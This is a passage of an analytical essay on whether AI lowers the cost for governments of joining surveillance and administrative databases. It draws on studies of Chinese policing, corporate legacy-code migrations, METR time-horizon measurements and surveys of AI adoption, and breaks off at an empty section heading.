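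In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy people has to buy off everyone, for example with welfare payments, but that once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them costs less. He tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that built population databases, ID scanners in hotels and stations, and later networks of street cameras. If someone on the watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop the journey.

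The project reached counties at different times, so Xu could compare how counties changed after they got it with how the others changed over the same years. Counties with the first phase spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, courts and prosecutors, depending on the method. Those that got street cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, against an average of 0.13, which he describes as almost a doubling. Their welfare spending grew more slowly.

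The doubling amounts to only about 60 extra known prisoners a year across roughly 660 pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, since the database includes only cases that human rights groups heard about. Xu also estimates that grain production in the pilot counties was nearly 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, which is hard to believe as an effect of surveillance. He takes the drop as a sign that officials cut support for farmers. It could also mean that the pilot counties were urbanizing faster than the rest, in which case they might have differed in other ways too.

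If both studies are roughly right, crude systems give a government some control, and better ones make control more precise and less labor-intensive. Xinjiang's camps needed a huge number of officials, while the counties Xu studied got results from a few dozen additional arrests, a much easier policy to sustain.

### Rulers who believe their own data

One argument that faulty data does limit power is that it eventually misleads the people who rely on it. In 1958 Chinese officials competing to please Mao Zedong reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real harvest was about 200 million. The state took its share according to the reports, and tens of millions of people starved in the famine that followed.

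Xinjiang's platform shows signs of the same decay. The official who described the arrest quotas said that when the platform lost track of someone, he would go to the person's home, ask whether they had been working in the fields, and record that all was well as soon as they said yes. There were too many checks to do properly, and everyone was tired of them. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, which gives them a reason to make up the answers.

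Ordinary people adapt as well. Xu notes that citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions, which leaves the ruler knowing less than before. In his data, the difference in political arrests between counties with and without the new cameras had vanished by 2017. He suggests that the police may have already locked up most dissidents or that people had learned to avoid notice, and says his data can't distinguish between the two. The vanished difference could therefore mean either that surveillance had succeeded or that it was failing.

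Indiscriminate punishment can also stop deterring people. The deterrent in the 99% example depended on organisers facing a higher risk of arrest than everyone else. Once police have quotas and arrest people for being lazy, obeying protects people much less, and those who expect to be arrested anyway may as well resist. Xu cites research showing that targeted repression deters protest better than random repression at every level of severity.

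In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, people protested against Covid restrictions there and then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. China's police had more cameras and AI than any other police force in the world, but they did not prevent the protests. They found some participants afterwards, apparently from phone location data. Within weeks the government abandoned the restrictions.

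These examples show that bad information limits how well a government can rule, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can stay in power. Mao led China until he died, 18 years after the false harvest reports, and the Communist Party survived the protests of 2022. The best counterexample is East Germany, where the regime fell in 1989 even though the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 staff in a country of 16 million. But by then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to save the regime, which is hard to blame on flaws in the Stasi's files.

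### What would settle the matter

Chinese police contracts could provide one test of whether partial data is enough to suppress protest. Beraja and colleagues collected 28,023 of them, and a researcher could separate the contracts that joined several databases from those that only bought recognition software for one. If unrest fell by about the same amount after both kinds, partial data is enough, and the difficulty of joining systems protects people much less than its defenders hope. If unrest fell only after databases were joined, that difficulty is worth preserving. Vague contracts would be hard to sort, and the count of unrest would have to come from sources the police can't influence.

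Historians could use archives to answer the question about misled rulers. Many Syrian intelligence files came to light when Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in December 2024. They could interview people who organised opposition, compile a list of them, and check how many the security services had identified beforehand, how many innocent people were in the same files, and what the services did to each group. If the services had found most of the organisers among a mass of false suspects, that would match the 99% example. If they had missed most of the organisers and filled their files with names reported to meet quotas or settle neighbours' grudges, that would support the view that bad data eventually leaves a ruler blind.

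## How far AI cuts the cost of joining systems

The argument that joining systems will become easier assumes that AI can do the work cheaply and in bulk. Software companies tested much of this assumption in 2025 and 2026, because they have old code of their own to deal with. AI was far better at some parts of the work than at others.

Suppose a police force wants to find out who employs the people who drove to a demonstration, and the employment register runs on 40-year-old COBOL software. Someone has to do seven tasks to get the answer.

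| Job | In this example | When a mistake usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the old code | Find out how the register records a change of employer | When someone relies on the result |
| Matching fields | Decide which column holds the current employer | When someone relies on the result |
| Record linkage | Decide which A. Novak owns the car | When officers visit the wrong person |
| Writing the connection | Write a program that requests and translates records | Within seconds, if it fails to run |
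| Testing | Try the program on cases with known answers | Later, if the tests missed a case |
| Moving live data | Copy the register, or move its users to a new one | On the day of the switch |
| Winning permission | Get the register's owner to agree | In court, perhaps months later |

AI has improved fastest at work where mistakes show immediately. Developers train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work computers can't easily check may not have benefited as much. Of the seven jobs, only writing the connection is clearly easy for a computer to check.

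### Reading code that nobody documented

An old program is often the only complete record of the rules it applies, because programmers change the code for decades without updating its documentation.

Large language models can now describe such code in plain English. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that its AI tool had worked through nine million lines of old code since January and saved its programmers an estimated 280,000 hours, or about 31 hours per thousand lines. The programmers still had to write the replacement code themselves.

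It is hard to tell whether an AI's description of a program is right. Researchers normally compare an AI's summary with one that an expert wrote, but old COBOL programs usually have no such summary. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) proposes combining several automatic checks, because none is good enough alone. The resulting measure of confidence would help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it would not guarantee that the summary had caught, for example, an exception for one group of pensioners.

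Models also have less COBOL to learn from than Python or JavaScript. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes a model trained specifically on COBOL that translated between COBOL and Java much better than general-purpose models. Experienced COBOL developers also found it more reliable, but said human oversight and knowledge of the surrounding system were still essential. General models are catching up. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* announced stronger results in several languages with little training data. Its tests included migrating a COBOL codebase.

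Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of these models would handle a real tax system, because organisations rarely publish their COBOL. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) tries to fill the gap by using AI agents to degrade clean programs until they resemble code that people have patched for decades. The paper describes AI modernisation as promising but still hard to validate and control.

Even an AI that read code perfectly could not tell from the code alone whether anyone still runs a program, or which version of another program it depends on in practice. Engineers at the financial data company Bloomberg therefore gave their AI logs of what the live systems did, as Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*. They came to regard the logs as essential for one type of program, though they did not run a comparison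 without them. A ministry could do the same if its old computers keep such logs.

### Thousands of changes and a queue

The best evidence on AI and large bodies of old code comes from migrations, in which a company makes similar changes to thousands of programs. *SDAD* (2026) summarises a twelve-month study of 39 migrations at Google, in which three developers put through 595 changes containing 93,574 edits. AI wrote about three-quarters of the changes and just under 70% of the edits, and the developers thought the work took roughly half as long as it would have by hand. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes another Google migration, which updated 5,359 files in three months. Programmers accepted about 87% of the AI's code unchanged, and the main bottleneck was the time people took to review it.

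Google keeps most of its code in one shared store, where a single change can update every program it affects. Bloomberg's code belongs to many separate teams, so its experience is closer to a government's. A central group used AI to propose changes to other teams' programs, and each team decided whether to accept them. The changes replaced old tools for building and packaging software without altering what the programs did. The table shows the status of these changes on 30 June 2026, at least two months after the AI proposed each one.

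| | C++ projects | Python projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects the group wanted to change | about 6,700 | about 1,900 |
| Changes the AI proposed | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 698 (34%) | 31 (11%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8%) | 64 (22%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (58%) | 199 (68%) |
| Average AI running time | 48 seconds | 7.2 minutes |

The group estimated that a person would need about two working days to make one of the C++ changes. The AI took 48 seconds, which is more than a thousand times faster, not counting the months engineers spent building the tools around it. But the teams accepted changes at a steady pace that depended little on how fast the AI produced them.

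Corchero and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to how early mistakes showed up. The tools could build each C++ project and run its tests before anyone saw the proposed change, so the owners received changes that already worked. A Python project could pass all the automatic checks and still fail when its owners put it into service. The C++ projects were also more alike, so fixing a problem in one often fixed it in many.

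Someone who expects AI to remove friction can reply that these changes were low priority. They had no deadline, and owners who accepted them took on risk for little gain. Bloomberg does complete urgent migrations, with central funding and a deadline. A ruler could likewise order every agency to accept a change by a set date.

The low acceptance rates also understate how much the AI helped. The owners of 34 of the 51 Python projects that had rejected a change later made the same move themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the AI's work. All of this comes from the people who built the system, who acknowledge they might be biased in its favour.

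An order from above would shorten the queue, but the owners would still have to test the changes. The changes waited partly because the owners were indifferent, which an order can overcome, and partly because they doubted that the changes worked.

### Which field and which person

Bloomberg's engineers also ran into a simple version of field matching. A Python program may refer to a component by one name when its supplier publishes it under another. For example, a program that imports "PIL" needs the package "pillow". A wrong match passes the early checks and fails only when the program runs. The engineers built one company-wide list from the components that live systems had loaded, so the AI no longer had to work out each match from scratch.

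A government could build a similar dictionary for its databases. AI can often work out what a column contains from its values as well as its heading. For example, a column called "D7" that is full of dates between 1930 and 2008 probably contains birth dates. Columns with subtler meanings are harder. What "household" means, for instance, may depend on a decision that an official never wrote down. In a 2024 test of matching fields in hospital records to a standard medical format, one AI system's first choice was right for roughly six or seven fields in ten. Newer models probably do better, but a person still has to find the wrong matches.

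Language models have made record linkage easier to set up. Older matching programs needed thousands of pairs of records that people had labelled as the same or different. In published tests on product listings and academic papers, models such as GPT-4 did about as well with few labelled examples or none. These results may not hold for records about people, who sometimes have reason to avoid being matched.

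Two registers with ten million people in each produce 100 trillion possible pairs of records. That is too many for AI to compare, so ordinary software has to rule out nearly all of them first. If this left 500,000 doubtful pairs, clerks spending two minutes on each would need almost 17,000 hours, or more than nine years of one person's work. An AI model that cost a tenth of a cent per pair would do the job for $500.

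A model that compares two records can use only what they contain, so it could not tell apart voters who share a name and birth date any better than a simple rule could. AI might tell them apart by searching other databases, but the government would need access to those first. AI therefore removes much of the delay in record linkage, but missing data still limit how accurate the links can be.

### Typing into the old screen

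Many old systems have no interface for other programs, and people use them by typing into a screen. An AI agent that can see a screen and control a keyboard could do this too, without anyone changing the old code.

These agents have improved quickly. In 2024 researchers released OSWorld, a test of 369 everyday computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best AI model completed 12%. Anthropic reported 61% for one of its models in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The test uses modern software, so it is only indirect evidence of how well agents would operate a 1980s benefits terminal. Such a terminal may be easier to read because it shows only text, but it can respond to a wrong key in strange ways.

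A screen agent could do the retyping that UK case workers do for Pension Credit applications. It could also copy a whole database by opening and reading each record. If each record took ten seconds, one agent would need almost 16 years to copy a register of 50 million vehicles, while a thousand agents would need about six days. This might slow the old system down, and would be obvious to anyone who checked its logs.

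Screen agents matter politically mainly because they need only a user's account, while a normal connection needs the cooperation of the people who maintain the system and often of the supplier. An official who can already look up one record at a time could let an agent use their account and end up with something close to a copy of the database. Rules that limit which officials have access, but not how many records they may open, would do little to prevent this.

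### Testing and the day of the switch

The hardest part of replacing an old system is proving that the new one does the same thing. Programmers often run both on the same inputs and compare the results. AI can write the comparison code and investigate the differences, but somebody has to decide which system is right, since the old one may have been wrong for years.

Bloomberg's engineers let AI write more of the changes as models improved, but never let it judge whether a change was correct. They feared that a single error of judgement could spread to hundreds of projects. Ordinary programs checked the changes instead, which is possible only where someone can state in advance what a correct result looks like.

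When an organisation moves live data to a new system, everything has to work at once. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system over a weekend. The data arrived safely, but the new system failed under the load and locked up to 1.9 million customers out of their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. The project lacked adequate testing, not programmers, so faster programming would probably not have saved it.

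The most ambitious government plan of this kind was for the Social Security Administration, whose systems contained more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016. The agency had once expected replacing its core software to take about five years. In March 2025, Wired reported that DOGE wanted to move the agency off COBOL within months, and people who knew the systems warned that this could interrupt payments to millions of pensioners. The rewrite was not finished that year.

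The agency has since made more progress correcting its data than rewriting its code. In October 2026 it said it had corrected millions of records in its Social Security number database (Robles, 2026, *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*). The agency presented this as fraud prevention, while at least one outside group raised concerns. If the corrections are right, they could make the government's citizenship checks more accurate without anyone having to replace the old code.

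Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has set itself a similar test. It has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). If Cisco is running on the new code by late 2028, it will be much harder to argue that replacing legacy code stays slow.

### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

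METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster.

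The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, in autumn 2028.

Statisticians have checked this measure and mostly confirmed the trend. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI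 time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Early progress through that range was therefore easier than it looked, but progress since then has been on tasks that do get harder with length.

For integration, it matters more whether the tasks resemble the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, not for a programmer who has maintained the system for 20 years. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In METR's November update, none of the new AI evaluations that models designed was useful to METR's staff, according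 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside AI companies are also lower. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of coding agents. In October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code has to fit into a large system already in use, so it is the closest of these tasks to integration work.

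In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares these figures with forecasts that extend METR's trend and argues that the forecasts are far too high. At an 80% success rate, one such projection gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and nine minutes. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because staff may give agents tasks that nobody could finish, and the projection rests on an index of other benchmarks. But OpenAI's figures roughly doubled or more in seven months, so even the lower estimates show rapid improvement.

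METR also distinguishes long tasks from collections of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because many workers can share them. Debugging a complex system is a long task, because each repair reveals a new problem. Most work on joining databases consists of many short tasks. A government that needs 190 connections, or judgements on half a million doubtful pairs of records, can give each one to a separate copy of a model, so even a model with a short time horizon would be enough. Replacing a hospital's records system or a tax authority's core software, however, is a long task.

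Tests of whole programs fit this pattern. Corchero and colleagues cite a benchmark in which AI successfully modernised 91% of projects with fewer than 10,000 lines of code but only 15% of those with more than 50,000. Newer models will have raised both figures. AI is therefore likely to speed up copying and linking data before it speeds up replacing systems, and so to help governments watch people before it helps them run institutions without people.

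### Engineering's share of the calendar

AI that speeds up engineering can save at most the time a project spends on engineering. If engineering takes up a share s of the project's time and AI makes it k times faster, the project takes 1 − s + s/k of its original time. With engineering ten times faster, a project that was 40% engineering takes 0.6 + 0.04, or 64% as long as before. One that was 80% engineering takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 28% as long. Even if engineering took no time, the two projects would still take 60% and 20% as long.

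The price of AI will rarely stop a government from joining its systems. In a small case study in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent took just under five minutes per migration, at a cost of $4.19, on average. The most complex migrations cost $10.23. Even if connecting two government databases cost a hundred times as much as one of those, 190 connections would cost less than $200,000.

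Google's developers thought that AI had halved the time their migrations took, which gives a rough idea of how much of the work was drafting code. If AI made drafting ten times faster and changed nothing else, drafting must have been about 56% of the work. If it made drafting only three times faster, the share was 75%. Google has modern tools, good tests and no legal dispute about who may see the code. Drafting should be a smaller share of a project that joins two ministries' records, because lawyers and data owners take up more of the time, though poorly documented systems would raise the share again.

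Dates alone do not show what share of the time went to engineering. When the US government built its citizenship database, 51 of the 58 days passed before the two agencies signed their agreement. The engineers had probably started long before then, so their work probably took more than the final week. The formula assumes that the jobs are done one after another, but a determined government can do several at once.

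In the example where engineering was 40% of the project, the other 60% includes tests and legal review, which a ruler may also decide to skip. Engineering's share of the project then rises towards 100%, and the benefit of AI rises with it. AI and lawlessness therefore reinforce each other, since AI cuts the engineering delay and lawlessness cuts the rest.

### Mistakes that land on the ruler

AI also adds delays, because it produces code faster than people can review it. If review takes up 10% of the project in the first example and AI doubles that work, the project takes 74% as long as before, not 64%.

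The code may also be insecure. In July 2025 the security company Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, tested more than 100 models and reported that 45% of their code samples contained known types of security weakness. Models have improved since then, and AI can search code for weaknesses. But each new connection gives an intruder another route between databases, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

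A ruler may accept many of these faults, as the authorities in Xinjiang accepted arrests over clerical errors. A government that only wants to read other agencies' records could probably let AI build the links with little review and fix errors when officers complained.

But some mistakes would hurt the ruler directly. A faulty change to the army's payroll could leave soldiers unpaid. A careless connection could let a foreign intelligence service or the opposition copy the files. Hackers who broke into a developer of Russia's conscription register published what they found. Rulers can therefore be careless about links that only read data on powerless people, but they have to be nearly as careful as anyone else about systems that pay their supporters or hold their secrets.

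### A trial that would find labour's share

Governments often join databases, so one of them could measure how much of the difficulty comes from the labour involved. It would randomly choose which approved projects get the best available AI tools and, separately, which have their legal agreements signed before work begins. Some projects would have both advantages, some one and some neither.

Each team would record how many hours people spent on each of the seven jobs and, on days when nothing happened, whom the project was waiting for. Researchers would compare how long the projects took and return a year later to count the errors. They would have to include abandoned projects, because leaving them out would make whichever group gave up most often look better than it was.

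The trial would not need to be large. If engineering is 80% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, projects with AI should take 28% as long as those without. If engineering is 40% of the time, they should take 64% as long at the same speedup. About two dozen projects with AI and two dozen without would usually be enough to tell these two possibilities apart, even though project lengths might typically differ by a factor of two for unrelated reasons.

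If AI saved much time only where the agreements were already signed, getting agencies to agree would be the main obstacle, and a government that could override its agencies would gain the most from AI. If AI saved a lot of time in both groups, labour would be the main obstacle, and systems would be getting easier to join wherever agencies could buy the tools. The trial would cover only ordinary, lawful projects, but a country could run it without first finding out how a government that ignored the law would behave.

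## How slowly organisations adopt AI, and who is slowed least

AI that makes integration cheaper helps an organisation only once people there use it and change how they work, which usually takes much longer than buying it. Electricity is a well-known example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but at the end of that decade electric motors provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), puts the share at about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. The share didn't pass 50% until around 1920.

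### Why factories kept their shafts

A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly used them to turn the shafts, which saved some energy. Later they put a separate motor on each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output that factories got from the same workers and equipment.

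The extra output came from redesigning the factory. Without heavy shafts to hold up, owners could use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that most owners waited to electrify because it did not pay to scrap working factories built for steam or water power. Electricity became much cheaper during the First World War, and in the 1920s firms had the money to build new factories. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. Electricity was not the only cause, because the end of mass immigration raised industrial wages by at least half and gave employers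 another reason to reorganise.

A pensions agency whose COBOL system still pays everyone on time is in much the same position as the owner of a working steam plant. Replacing the system would be very risky and bring little benefit at first. David describes a similar stage in computing, when companies bought personal computers and ran software that imitated mainframe terminals. An AI agent that types into a 1980s benefits screen is probably at the same stage, since it saves clerks' time but leaves the office organised as it was.

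David warned against using the pace of electrification to forecast how fast computers would be adopted, because that depends on decisions that people have not yet made. The history is better evidence about who adopts a technology first. Firms that were building new factories could use electricity fully at once, while firms whose old factories were still good had to wait until those wore out.

### Why the accounts get worse first

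Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology spends heavily on training, redesigned procedures and usable data. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly do not count what the hours produce, so productivity seems to fall at first. It rises sharply later, when the firm uses what it has built. A graph of productivity over this period looks like the letter J.

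Suppose a firm has 100 hours of labour a year and makes one unit of goods an hour. In each of two years it spends 10 of those hours reorganising, which adds 0.1 units to what an hour of production can make from then on. The last column values each hour of reorganising at the goods it would otherwise have made.

| Year | Hours making goods | Hours reorganising | Goods made | Measured output per hour | Output per hour including the reorganising |
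|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The accounts show a 10% fall in the first year, but only because the firm has moved effort into something the accounts leave out. In the third year they show a 21% jump, when the true improvement is 9%. A ministry that spent a year agreeing on what "household" means would look just as unproductive, because it could count only its staff's hours.

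Some of the early loss is real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined two Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers, for 2017 and 2021, with records of how tens of thousands of businesses performed. At first, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use went with a 1.3% fall in plants' productivity and a build-up of unfinished stock. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues think this applies only to firms that were on the margin of adopting AI at all, and such a large figure deserves caution. Early adopters that survived grew faster later on, on average.

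Much of the loss was at older plants. About half of their decline came from giving up management routines that had worked well, such as structured tracking and review of production. Among younger plants, more AI use was associated with about 2% faster growth in output per hour between 2017 and 2021. The AI systems were mostly used for prediction or recognition and predated the spread of chatbots, so the size of the effects may have changed. The reason for them is probably the same, because plants with settled routines still have more to disrupt.

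A J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, favours organisations that can afford the fall. A large company can pay for two bad years out of profits, and a security service with a secret budget never has to show that its productivity rose.

### A quarter of American firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the period ending on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultant Kent Applied. The bureau then changed its question to ask about "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, as Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since 25.0% said yes in the period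 ending on 1 November.

The share is therefore growing by about eight percentage points a year. If that continued, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029. That is much faster than electrification, which took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50%, but the bureau's measure is less demanding than David's. It includes a plumber who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement, whereas a factory had to replace its source of power to count towards David's figure.

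Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer version of the survey, which went to about 1.2 million businesses. Roughly one in ten replied. They report that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

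Other surveys give very different totals because they ask different people about different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% of firms that used AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI at work. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI, apparently based on data from the payments firm Ramp, whose customers are unlikely to be typical.

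In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier and 7.7% in 2021, according to official figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. These figures leave out the smallest firms, so they aren't directly comparable with the American ones. Adoption varies more within Europe than between Europe and America, from 42% of firms in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. Danish and Romanian firms can buy the same models and are subject to much the same EU technology law, so neither explains why the share of firms using AI is eight times as high in Denmark.

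American businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. By the end of 2025, their forecasts were almost exactly right.

### Small gains and stalled pilots

Few executives have noticed any benefit so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. They are well placed to notice a big change, but could easily miss a gain of 1%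 among everything else that affects sales.

Studies that use company accounts find that AI has modest or uneven effects on productivity. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of this research, includes a study of EU and US firms from 2019 to 2024 in which AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in large firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large listed companies that have adopted AI more deeply do not consistently have higher revenue per employee. It also notes that less productive firms may be more eager to try AI, which would hide a real benefit.

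The most quoted figure about failure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. The project reviewed about 300 publicly announced initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. Conference-goers are not a random sample, and a pilot that doesn't affect profits within a few months can still produce returns later, as the J-curve would predict. The report's explanation for stalled pilots is more useful than the figure. It attributed them mostly to tools that did not fit into the way people worked or learn from their corrections, and seldom to the models themselves.

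### Revenue tells another story

The growth of AI developers' revenue is the best evidence against slow adoption, because customers do not usually spend much more on something that is useless to them. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in the first eight months of 2025.

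Both kinds of evidence can be right. The Census share grew by about two-fifths in a year, while OpenAI's revenue more than tripled. Some of that revenue came from consumers and from abroad, but much of the rest must have come from existing business customers who were spending far more. A survey that asks each firm for a yes or no doesn't measure this increase, because it counts a software company that runs coding agents all day the same as a shop that uses a chatbot once a fortnight.

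If a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the growth, average adoption is a poor guide to how much AI concentrates power. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion could accurately describe the economy as a whole while a few hundred organisations adopt AI many times faster.

### Large, young or close to the model

Large firms are ahead on most measures. According to Willison's analysis of Census data, an average of 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the six surveys up to early October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Since the start of the year, the share has risen by about a third among the largest firms and almost as much among all firms. The largest firms have therefore gained more percentage points, but the ratio between their adoption rate and that of all firms has barely changed.

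Size helps because a large firm can build a tool once and use it in fifty places. McElheran and colleagues also found that plants without AI became more productive when they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. A small business has to learn just as much but can apply what it learns in only one office.

By contrast, Yotzov and colleagues found that older firms use AI less. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, studied about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021 and found that AI use was associated with cloud computing and newer forms of data analysis, but not with older on-premises computers. Plants that were already more productive were no more likely to use AI. An old conglomerate therefore has the advantage of scale but the disadvantage of legacy systems, while a start-up has neither.

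AI developers have neither disadvantage. They are rich, most are young, and they keep their work in code and documents that a model can read. They can also use their models before anyone else, without a supplier's permission. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers said they used the company's model, Claude, in about 60% of their work and felt about 50% more productive. The executives in Yotzov's survey who used AI averaged an hour and a half a week. The two groups do different jobs, and Anthropic's staff have reasons to like its product. People also misjudge such gains. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI although they believed it had made them faster. But even if the true gain at Anthropic was a third of what its staff reported, it was large compared with the 1.4% productivity gain that executives elsewhere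 expected over three years.

It is harder to say how governments compare. Britain's National Audit Office found in an autumn 2023 survey that 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. The Census Bureau found a far lower share among American firms at the time. But the British question was broader, and most government bodies are so large that at least one team in each is likely to have tried AI.

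A government also loses less than a company by adopting AI slowly. A shop that falls behind loses customers to its rivals, but people cannot switch to a quicker tax authority, and a police force with poor software is still the only body that may arrest people. Slow adoption therefore shifts sales between companies quite directly, but it shifts authority from governments to companies only if officials come to depend on a company to use that authority.

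### What a year behind amounts to

AI improves so fast that even a short lag seems enormous. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that models can manage, doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. An organisation six months behind would have models that manage tasks about a third as long, and one two years behind would have models that manage tasks about a hundredth as long.

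With the best public models at 27 hours, an organisation a year behind would be using models at about 2.7 hours. If the trend continued and the lag stayed the same, the figures a year later would be about 270 and 27 hours. The leader would still be ten times ahead, but the gap in hours would also have grown tenfold.

A model that can handle tasks ten times as long does not give an organisation ten times the power, partly because many jobs involve only short tasks. For example, a police force with last year's model could judge uncertain matches between records as well as one with this year's.

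Models also do only part of an organisation's work, and the rest still waits for people, vehicles and courts. A ministry with an old model can legally open tax files that a company with the newest model cannot.

A lag is also easier to close than the arithmetic suggests, because a ministry that starts late can buy the latest model and skip the earlier ones, much as a firm that built its first factory in 1925 never had to install a steam engine. But it still has to reorganise, so early adopters keep the lead they gained by spending years cleaning data and training staff.

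The lag matters most in direct contests, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. If hackers can find a flaw in an hour with a new model, and an agency would need a month to find it with an older one, the agency may lose its data even though its systems are adequate for every other purpose. The lag would also matter if AI developers could use their models to build better ones faster, because their lead could then grow.

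### Whoever does the joining

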